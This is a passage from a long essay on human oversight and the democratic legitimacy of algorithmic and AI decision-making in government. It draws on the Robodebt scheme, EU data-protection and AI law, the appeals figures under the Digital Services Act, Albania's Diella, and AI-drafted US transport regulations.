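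In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

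The driver neglected her job and was partly to blame, but lapses like hers are predictable. The Straits Times article also describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. A company that relies on one person to stay attentive for hours while almost nothing happens shares responsibility for what follows.

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, makes a similar argument about government in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He warns that requiring human oversight can let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a faulty algorithm onto junior staff. If a benefits office gives a reviewer 160 refusals a day, or three minutes each, the reviewer will eventually approve a wrongful one. To decide who is at fault, an investigator could give the same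 file to other competent reviewers with the same three minutes. If most of them also approve the refusal, the problem is the workload or the software.

### Where algorithms decide better

People are often unreliable even without machines, which weakens the case for human review. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another judge in the same court granted it to 88%.

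The best-known evidence that software can do better comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict which defendants would miss a court date. Testing it was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reach judges more or less by chance, and some judges are more lenient than others, so the researchers used the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what would happen if stricter judges chose whom to jail by predicted risk.

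In these simulations, the city could have cut missed court dates and new crimes by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in either. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. They also seem to have been inconsistent, because a model that merely imitated their usual decisions did better than they did.

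One reply is that the simulations replace the judge, while in real courts the judge stays and can ignore the score. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often override recommendations to release people, and that they are often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. This evidence is a good reason not to expect the full gains in practice, but it is a weak defence of judges, and someone could also use it to argue for taking the decision away from them.

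A better reply is that a prediction of missed court dates doesn't account for the harm of jailing someone, who may lose a job or custody of a child. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may have other aims and checked some of them, including reducing violent crime and racial disparities, but they could check only aims that appear in the data.

Green also mentions an encouraging exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and they overrode many of its errors. They had heard or read the allegation itself, whereas the score was based on administrative records. Reviewers are probably most useful when they have information that the software lacks. A benefits office might therefore get more from a ten-minute phone call to the claimant than from a second look at the file the agent has already processed.

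### What the law requires

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, and fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely. Green argues that almost none of the 41 rest on evidence that people can provide the oversight expected of them. He wants each agency to publish evidence that its algorithm and its human check both work, and to win public approval before it uses them. This would be slow, but an agency could collect much of the evidence in a trial on old cases.

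The most influential of these laws is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

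The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could add an employee who approves everything. European data protection authorities reject this, and their guidance says the overseer must have the competence and authority to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

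Under this ruling, what reviewers actually do matters more than their job description. If an agent at the benefits office recommends refusals and staff accept 99% of them, a court might well treat the recommendation as the decision. To avoid that, the office would need to show that staff catch the agent's bad recommendations.

The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, and given the experiments,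 awareness of the bias is unlikely to be enough.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Robodebt

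Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm an authority can do when it removes human checks from routine cases and then ignores the people who object. The scheme looked for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the later public inquiry. Software compared the income people reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person supplied no payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit for each one.

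This assumed that people earned the same amount all year. An expert witness to the inquiry explained in The Conversation that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half, earning nothing and claiming a benefit. Averaging gives an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit. The student receives a demand for A$2,275 but owes nothing.

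The agency had matched data before Robodebt, but with more human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Previously, an official would investigate a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for a job they had left five years earlier. Because each case took so little staff time, the agency could go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

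Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services warned in early 2015, before the scheme began, that averaging would need a change in the law. The proposal to the cabinet didn't disclose the plan to use averaging, and the inquiry found the proposal misleading.

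Appeals worked for individuals but didn't stop the scheme. A tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the agency kept using it. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions and the government didn't appeal them, so no higher court made a ruling that would have applied to everyone. In 2019, two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service. The agency dropped Masterton's debt before the court could rule. In November, the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

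The government stopped relying on averages alone that month. In 2020 it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion and cut every debt based on averaging to zero, according to the report page of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the inquiry's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

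An official who asked for the student's payslips would have seen that there was no debt, but one ordered to apply averaging would have produced the same unlawful debts more slowly. The mistake was in the rule, so checking individual cases could have stopped it only if somebody had the authority to question the rule. The agency also had plenty of time to act. In the latency formula, *t*(notice) was practically zero, while *t*(decide) was nearly five years.

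### Review after the decision

Review after a decision involves several steps:

1. **Notice:** the authority tells the person that it has made a decision.
2. **Reasons:** it explains the decision well enough for the person to dispute it.
3. **Appeal:** somebody who didn't make the decision looks at it again.
4. **Reversal:** that person changes it if it was wrong.
5. **Repair:** the authority makes up for the harm and looks for others affected by the same mistake.

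Robodebt failed most clearly at the last step. EU law now requires fuller reasons than it used to. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

The best figures on appeals come from the Digital Services Act, which lets users complain to the platform and then to an independent body outside the courts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions in about two years. Maynard calculated a more recent rate from the platforms' own reports. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of these independent bodies, which handles disputes about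 Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms.

| Who reviewed the decisions | Period | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | About two years to early 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms that disclosed outcomes | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, wholly or partly |
| All independent bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
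| Appeals Centre Europe, where it could see the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so these high rates don't mean that platforms get a third or more of all their decisions wrong. The 59% also includes complaints about posts that a platform had refused to remove. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the disputed decisions to remove users' own content and 63% of those to leave content online.

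Most people who go to Appeals Centre Europe never have their case judged on its merits. The centre made about 10,300 decisions in the year, and in 72% of them the platform hadn't supplied the content. When that happens, the centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging the case. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but by the end of March 2026 the centre had received the content and ruled on fewer than 150.

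A user may win and still see no change, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms. Some users do get results. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, and Meta restored it in March. But platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried out the decisions. A decision also takes 65 days on average, and by then a user who relied on the account for income may have lost most of it.

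### The errors that nobody appeals

Suppose an authority makes a million decisions against people in a year, such as refusals and fines, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrong. If 5% of the people wronged appeal and all of them win, the authority corrects 1,000 errors and leaves 19,000 in place. The 5% may be too high, since uploaders dispute only about one Content ID claim in 200.

The authority can't work out its error rate from its appeals either. Suppose 0.3% of the 980,000 people it treated correctly also appeal and lose. The authority then receives about 3,940 appeals and reverses 25% of them. If only 0.1% of the correctly treated people appeal, it reverses 51%, although its decisions are just as accurate. A change in the reversal rate may therefore reflect only a change in who appeals.

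A random audit avoids this problem because staff choose the cases by lot. For a true error rate *p* and a sample of *n* decisions, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 2,400, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. The auditors would find around 48 errors and could conclude that the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%. At half an hour per case, the audit would take 1,200 hours, roughly one full-time employee for a year. Checking all one million decisions would take 500,000 hours.

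The audit corrects only those 48 errors, but it can help find many of the others. Suppose that 29 of the 48 concern people with two employers, who account for 4% of all decisions. A sensible authority would then reopen all 40,000 decisions about people with two employers, without waiting for appeals. If the sample is typical, about 12,000 of those decisions are wrong, so 20,000 hours of work would correct 60% of all the errors, including errors affecting people who never complained.

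An audit still depends on auditors who can recognise an error. Auditors who treated income averaging as correct would have found nothing wrong with the student's debt. The auditors should therefore work independently of the department that wrote the rule, and some should be free to ask whether the rule is lawful.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need five things, whether they work before or after the decision. An office can check most of them from its own records.

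| Condition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time to study the case | Reviewers close most files in less time than it takes to read them |
| Information beyond the recommendation | Reviewers can't contact the claimant or see the original documents |
| Authority to overrule the software | A manager has to approve every change |
| No penalty for overruling it | Managers count overturned decisions against a reviewer's targets |
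| A decision that can still be undone | The money has stopped, or the eviction has happened, before the review |

Time is the easiest requirement to estimate. If the benefits office spends 20 minutes reviewing each of its 2,000 daily refusals, it needs about 110 reviewers, each working six hours a day. If it can't afford them, it would do better to review only some refusals, but properly, perhaps those of claimants with irregular earnings and a random sample of the rest. It should tell the other claimants that no person has reviewed their refusal, so that they know to ask for a review.

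The office can test reviewers much as it tests monitors, by slipping files with known errors into their normal work. If reviewers catch 20 of 100 such files, the office has good evidence that the review is mostly nominal. It should use the result to change the workload or the screen design before it blames anyone, because reviewers who are blamed will start overturning good decisions to protect themselves. The same test can show whether it helps to hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has written down an answer, as Green and Chen's results suggest.

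An office can penalize reviewers for overruling the software without having a rule against it. A reviewer who spends an hour on the phone with one claimant falls behind colleagues who approve everything the software recommends. Managers could leave overturned cases out of speed targets, or judge reviewers by how many of their decisions hold up in a later audit.

Whether a decision can still be undone depends partly on the claimant's savings, because someone without a month's rent in the bank may lose their home while waiting for a correction. Two weeks of continued payments after a refusal may run out before the claimant gets an answer. If the office took as long over appeals as Appeals Centre Europe does over disputes, it would have to keep paying for more than two months or decide urgent cases much faster.

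## What legitimacy requires when AI serves goals set democratically

A claimant who wins an appeal in time may still ask what right the agency had to let an AI agent handle the claim. People who see AI as a tool can answer that nothing important has changed. The legislature decided who should get the benefit and how many mistakes it would tolerate. The agency uses software, like any other office equipment, to carry out those decisions, and its head answers to a minister for the result. Every link in the authorisation chain still runs from one person to another.

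### Delegates that democracies already accept

Many people find this no more troubling than what governments already do. Unelected officials decide who gets housing benefit, following a manual they didn't write. Central banks, which O'Reilly takes as his model, have even more freedom. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target, and a committee at the Bank sets the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to blind deference, but she accepts this kind as long as citizens can examine and contest the decisions.

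*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggests that the mathematical properties of algorithms could make them more faithful agents of democratic institutions than human officials are. Unlike a program, an official may want to help a relative or may dislike the new government's policy. But officials can also refuse an order, explain themselves, and lose their jobs in ways that software can't.

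In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and never acted on it. Software that selects tax returns would have processed the names like any other input. Some language models do refuse requests, but whoever runs the model can often change its instructions or switch to another one. A government could also fairly ask who authorised a supplier's product to overrule it. Many officials don't refuse when they should, as Robodebt showed, but the faithfulness that Coglianese hopes for still has a drawback, because a perfectly faithful agent would never refuse.

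Explanations are harder to compare, because a language model could draft the governor's letter in seconds. The letter is useful mainly because the governor has to defend it afterwards. A parliamentary committee can compare it with last year's letter, ask what the Bank would have done if oil prices had fallen, and notice when the governor avoids a question. A model can also generate answers to such questions, but nobody is committed to them.

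The prospect of dismissal makes officials careful, but it has no such effect on software, even though an office can switch software off faster than it can dismiss an official. Democracies do accept some delegates who are hard to remove. US law, for example, protects Federal Reserve governors from dismissal without cause, but they serve fixed terms and Congress can rewrite their mandate. Software would fit this comparison only if a person could refuse, explain and be dismissed on its behalf.

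### Whether existing law is enough

*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, is the fullest legal defence of the tool view. They argue that agencies could use machine learning to decide cases and even make rules without much change to administrative law, which controls what agencies may do and how. Their argument has to pass several legal tests, three of which matter most here.

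The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate decisions to agencies if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs a more exact goal, because its designers have to write it as a quantity to maximise or minimise. Courts are also wary of delegation to private firms, which have their own interests, but an algorithm has none. This is a good answer to the constitutional question of whether Congress can delegate decisions to an algorithm. It is less satisfying politically, because a contractor may choose the exact quantity and Congress may never see it.

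Legitimacy also requires due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. In the leading case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits, the Supreme Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

The benefits office can do the same calculation. It refuses 2,000 claims a day, and if 2% of those refusals are wrong, it makes 40 errors a day. A ten-minute phone call before each refusal would take about 333 hours a day. If the calls prevented half of the errors, the office would spend about 17 hours of staff time per error prevented, which seems reasonable when a family's rent is at stake. But if better software had already cut the error rate to 0.2%, the office would spend about 167 hours per error prevented.

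By this test, the more accurate the software is, the less procedure the office owes to claimants. That is reasonable if somebody independent has measured the error rate, but dangerous if the figure comes from the supplier. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test also ignores dignity, since people may care about being heard even when it doesn't change the outcome. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) recognise a similar concern and, in a summary of their article, advise governments to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public.

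Finally, agencies must give reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Department of Transportation's road safety agency, which had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency had doubts about the seatbelts, but it hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags alone. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that an agency can meet this duty by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Critics doubt this. One worry listed in *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) is that AI can't take part in democratic reason-giving at all.

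How convincing the explanation is depends on the question. A description of the model and its test results is a decent answer to a senator who asks why the tax office examines some returns and not others. But if the claimant whose former husband slept on her sofa asks why the office treats them as a couple, she can't learn from that description which facts counted against her. She needs to know that the office relied on, say, the shared meals, so she can reply that he was too ill to cook.

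### What an agency may lose

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, think the debate about due process misses a deeper problem. Legislatures give agencies great power because agencies are supposed to know their field and adapt quickly when conditions change. An agency that hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand gives up the knowledge that justified its power. It may win every lawsuit about procedure and still lack a good reason why it should decide, rather than the legislature or the software company.

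In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people receive. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her couldn't explain the cut. A lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. A court eventually stopped the state from using the system because the public hadn't received proper notice of the change.

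The missing notice is an example of a problem Citron had already described in *Technological Due Process*. American law lets the public comment when rules are made and lets the person affected be heard when a case is decided. Citron warns that automated systems do both jobs at once and can escape both sets of safeguards. A programmer who translates a benefits law into code has to settle details the law leaves open. Nobody invites comments on the code, and an official may simply apply it at the hearing. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software.

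Agencies can fairly reply that they often lacked expertise before they had any software, and that building a good system takes a lot of expertise. An agency that defines its own objective, tests the model on its own cases and corrects it may end up knowing more about its work than before. Calo and Citron would let agencies adopt tools that strengthen the basis of their authority, but not tools that weaken it.

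The two pairs of scholars therefore disagree less about law than about what usually happens to an agency's staff after it automates, which an outsider can check. An auditor could give caseworkers 50 files without the software's recommendation and see whether they reach sound decisions. The auditor could also change one fact in each file, such as the claimant's age, and ask staff to predict what the software will do. If they do much worse each year, the agency is losing the expertise that Calo and Citron have in mind. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, looks for a remedy inside agencies, in an "internal law" for algorithms, and tests like these could be part of it.

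American agencies also have a practical reason to keep their experts. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency's view can still persuade a court, but only if it reflects both experience and careful reasoning.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a piece of software called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for artificial intelligence. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. Rama promised that it would make bidding for state contracts "100% incorruptible".

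Diella's legal position is much more modest. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree appointing the ministers doesn't mention Diella, and that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The only legal basis is a clause in the separate decree that made Rama prime minister. In AI World's translation, the clause gives him "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Diella therefore seems to have no power to decide or sign anything. Rama also told critics that the government wasn't delegating final decisions to it, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian summary of a report in El País.

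That makes Diella a tool in law, with a named official responsible for its "functioning". But the decree doesn't settle whether that responsibility covers a contract that goes to the wrong firm. The opposition asked whether the police would arrest the programmer. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reported a year later that the government had never made anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and that the opposition had taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

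Diella may not have made any decisions yet that someone must answer for. The head of the procurement agency told the reporting network BIRN in September 2026 that the project was still in development and that officials had only just drafted the technical specifications. In November Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to *Më pak burokraci* (24 Orë, 2026), but presenting a policy is a spokesman's job. The state broadcaster's page carrying *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) also announces a second assistant, Gjoni. None of this is evidence that software chooses who gets a contract.

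Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director is under house arrest. ABC Color notes that there is no sign anybody used Diella itself to rig the tenders. Still, the case shows a weakness in the promise of incorruptible tenders, because honest evaluation can't make a tender fair if somebody has rigged its terms.

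Suppose software scores each bid by the formula

score = *w* × 100 × (lowest price / price) + (1 − *w*) × quality,

where quality runs from 0 to 100 and *w* is the weight given to price. Firm A bids €10 million with a quality of 70, and firm B bids €11 million with a quality of 85.

| Weight on price | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91.0 | 89.1 | A |
| 50% | 85.0 | 88.0 | B |

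The software applies either formula impartially, but an official who knows roughly what the two firms will offer can still choose the winner by choosing *w*. To prevent this, the government would have to publish the weights and the reasons for them before it knows who is bidding.

There was hardly any deliberation about procurement for Diella to shorten or record faster. When Rama presented his government's programme in parliament, he had Diella's recorded speech shown on the screens, and the session broke up within minutes amid shouting. Artan Fuga, a communications professor, told DW that the opposition debated an avatar when it should have debated the programme. The opposition had already disputed the election result, so the session might have gone badly even without the speech.

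### Regulations drafted in 20 minutes

The US Department of Transportation has a much less showy plan that could affect far more people. In January 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the department intended to use a version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. Its account draws on department records, meeting notes and interviews with six staff members. The department didn't comment.

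At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee noticed that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. The general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, although complex rules can take months or years. "We want good enough," he said, according to the notes. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI on an aviation rule it hadn't yet published.

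There are good reasons to want faster rules. If a safety rule would prevent ten deaths a year, a delay of seven months costs about six lives. Drafting is also only part of the process. The department normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones before a rule becomes final. Suppose a rule takes 24 months:

| Stage | Before | With AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
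| Analysis and drafting | 8 months | 1 month |
| White House review of the proposal | 3 months | 3 months |
| Public comment | 2 months | 2 months |
| Reading comments and revising | 8 months | 8 months |
| White House review of the final rule | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 24 months | 17 months |

The seven months saved were deliberation only if people used them to decide what the rule should say. If engineers and lawyers had already agreed which brakes to require and spent the time writing that up, Gemini would only speed up the writing. But the department would also lose deliberation if they had spent the time debating which brakes to require. The dates of the documents should help an outsider work out which happened. A memo that compares the options and predates the first AI draft is good evidence that people chose the rule. If the draft came first, staff may have edited it without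 asking whether a different rule would be better.

Faster drafting can also weaken public deliberation even if the comment period stays the same. Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone". Suppose the department proposes 50 rules a year and a consumer group has the staff to study 20 of them. If the department proposes 200, the group can still study only 20, so the share it studies falls from 40% to 10%. The constraint is then how many rules the public can study, which the department can't increase by hiring more staff of its own.

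The department explains its choice in the preamble of a proposed rule. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad" that Gemini could produce, but courts rely on that explanation when they judge whether a rule is reasonable. A language model can write plausible reasons for almost any choice, including reasons that nobody in the department considered. Ministers and secretaries often sign texts written by junior staff, and American courts seldom ask how well a decision-maker understood them. But a secretary who wants to know why the draft rejects airbags can ask the engineer who worked on it. If Gemini supplied the argument, there may be nobody to ask. A rule could therefore survive in court even though no official holds the reasons given for it.

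Coglianese and Lehr's argument fits this plan less well than it seems to. They were defending systems with a defined goal and a measurable error rate, such as one that predicts which trucks are unsafe. Drafting a brake rule with Gemini has no such defined goal, and nobody in ProPublica's account had measured how often its drafts were wrong. The department would have to rely on the simpler defense that people still make the decision, which is valid only if they actually do.

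Calo and Citron's worry fits better. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. AI didn't cause those losses, but it could hide them for a while because the drafts would keep coming. One employee understood that staff would mainly proofread, and a proofreader is unlikely to notice that a paragraph about gas pipelines leaves out the main cause of explosions. Researchers told ProPublica that the software could save time on research if closely supervised. That seems right, but supervising it closely takes the kind of people who have been leaving.

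### Five conditions

The arguments and the two cases suggest five conditions for calling an arrangement a tool in the service of democratic goals.

| Condition | Diella | AI drafting at the Department of Transportation |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful mandate | A decree makes Rama responsible for the system but gives it no stated powers | Congress has authorised the department to make rules |
| A goal open to revision | Unclear while the specifications are new | Largely met, since Congress can change the law and the public can comment |
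| Reasons an official can give as their own | No known decisions to explain | Doubtful if staff only proofread |
| Retained expertise | In doubt, with the head of the responsible agency under house arrest | Weakened by the loss of staff |
| A person who can be removed | Parliament can remove Rama, but who answers for a single decision is in dispute | The president can dismiss the secretary |

A mandate should name the function the software performs. A law that lets the benefits office "use modern technology" is too vague to authorise software to refuse claims. If the legislature is willing to let software approve claims but wants only people to refuse them, it should write that into the law.

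A goal is open to revision only if the office can change the software when the legislature changes its mind. If lowering the limit on wrongful refusals from 2% to 1% requires a new contract and nine months of work by the supplier, the legislature's vote will have no effect until that work is done. The office should ask the supplier for a trial change before signing the original contract.

An official who presents the reasons for a decision as their own should be able to say, without consulting the software, which fact decided the case and what would have changed the result. No single official could do this for 2,000 refusals a day. The head of the office could defend the general policy, and a caseworker could answer for each disputed refusal.

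Expertise fades without practice, so the office should have caseworkers decide some claims without the agents' help. If each of 100 caseworkers did two a week, the office would get about 10,000 such decisions a year. It could also compare them with the agents' decisions on the same claims to learn where the agents go wrong.

The person who can be removed must have had real control over the system. Dismissing a caseworker for a rule they couldn't change would only create another moral crumple zone. It would be better to remove whoever approved the software and could have stopped it, usually the head of the office or the minister. The successor must also be able to change the software's objective or switch it off. Otherwise, voters could replace the whole government and claimants would still get the same decisions.

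## What legitimacy requires when algorithms themselves govern

All five conditions assume that officials understand the software well enough to explain its decisions and change them. Three years later, the benefits office's agents might be deciding nearly every claim under procedures they have adjusted themselves, while the head of the office can report the totals but can't explain why the agents refused a particular family. It would be hard to call these agents a tool, because they settle how the rules apply and enforce the result. The office would then need a different account of what gives it the right to treat the family this way.

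### Rule by experts and rule by algorithms

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), modelled his argument on an older dispute about experts. The American philosopher David Estlund had asked what is wrong with epistocracy, or rule by the people who know best. As Danaher restates it, the case for epistocracy has four steps:

1. Some public decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on how anybody made them.
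2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which decisions meet that standard.
3. If those people hold most of the power, decisions are more likely to be good, and therefore more likely to be legitimate.
4. So decisions are more likely to be legitimate when the people who know best hold the power.

Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that people should have power over others because they know more. A doctor may know what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to plan your meals. People who hold power must justify it with reasons that those subject to it can understand and could reasonably accept, and many could reasonably reject "we know better".

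Danaher extends this to software. A tax authority that lets an algorithm choose whom to investigate, because it finds more evasion than inspectors do, is also handing over power on grounds of superior knowledge. He calls such a system an "algocracy" when algorithms structure how people can take part in it, and he means the word neutrally. His own argument is short:

- Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
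- Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
- Growing reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. People normally stock shelves by category, with books in one place and kitchen goods in another. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space and records the location. This wastes less space, and the workers know its purpose, but none of them could fill an order without the software. Danaher fears that public administration could end up in the same state through a series of sensible steps.

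Danaher thinks that knowing roughly what a system is for, as the warehouse workers do, is not enough, because an authority that coerces people must let them examine the factors behind its decisions if it is to treat them as moral equals. He also doubts that governments will manage to keep their systems understandable. Companies and agencies have reasons for secrecy, learning systems often can't produce explanations of their decisions, and programmers build each new algorithm on top of many others. If a few programmers understood the whole system, the public would then be ruled by experts.

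Danaher's first premise is too demanding if it means that ordinary people must be able to follow each procedure in detail, since few can follow even a tax code written by people. He replies that dependence on human experts is a compromise we should improve on if we can. That is reasonable, but it turns the argument into a comparison between software and the offices it replaces, and some software will do better. A lack of understanding is also not always the problem. Robodebt's income averaging was simple division by 26, which most people could understand. The agency did its damage by continuing to use the method after a tribunal had rejected it.

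### Resisting or adapting

If the threat is real, one response is to stop using such systems. Danaher thinks this is impractical, because the technology is already everywhere, and often undesirable. An understaffed tax authority that gives up its software will collect less money for schools and hospitals. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' biases, although programmers can build the same biases into code.

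The alternative is to keep the algorithms and find some other way for people to take part. Danaher considers four proposals.

| Proposal | Danaher's main objection |
|---|---|
| Require a person to review the algorithm | Some systems are too complex to review, and for the rest the public would depend on expert reviewers |
| Improve people's mental abilities with drugs or implants | Modest improvements wouldn't be enough, and not everybody would get them |
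| Let citizens record and monitor the authorities in turn | A recording doesn't explain how an algorithm reached its result |
| Give each citizen an algorithm of their own | Organisations with more data would gain more, and people would defer to their own assistant |

He concludes, rather pessimistically, that the best hope is to combine review with some form of enhancement. The fourth proposal's feasibility has changed most since he wrote. He expected that most people couldn't build their own assistant, but a claimant today can give a refusal letter to a chatbot and ask which points to dispute. That could help many people who would otherwise never appeal.

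Danaher's worry about deference has held up better. He pointed out that when people and computers played chess as teams, strong players were sometimes a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds almost nothing. A claimant who submits a chatbot's appeal without understanding it may well get her money, which is valuable, but she hasn't taken part in the decision in the sense he cares about.

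Danaher identifies a drawback of automation but gives no way to decide when it is too serious to accept. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, so better results could sometimes make up for less understanding. To apply his argument to an actual office, somebody has to specify what people need to understand and what they need to be able to do about it.

### Power that leaves nothing to disobey

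Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, starts from power, which he defines roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. His *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) is about "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people deal with each other, such as social networks, online marketplaces, search engines, chatbots and the software that monitors warehouse staff. An agent that handles all communication between a claimant and the benefits office would also count, but a risk score that a judge reads doesn't, because the judge and the defendant still meet directly.

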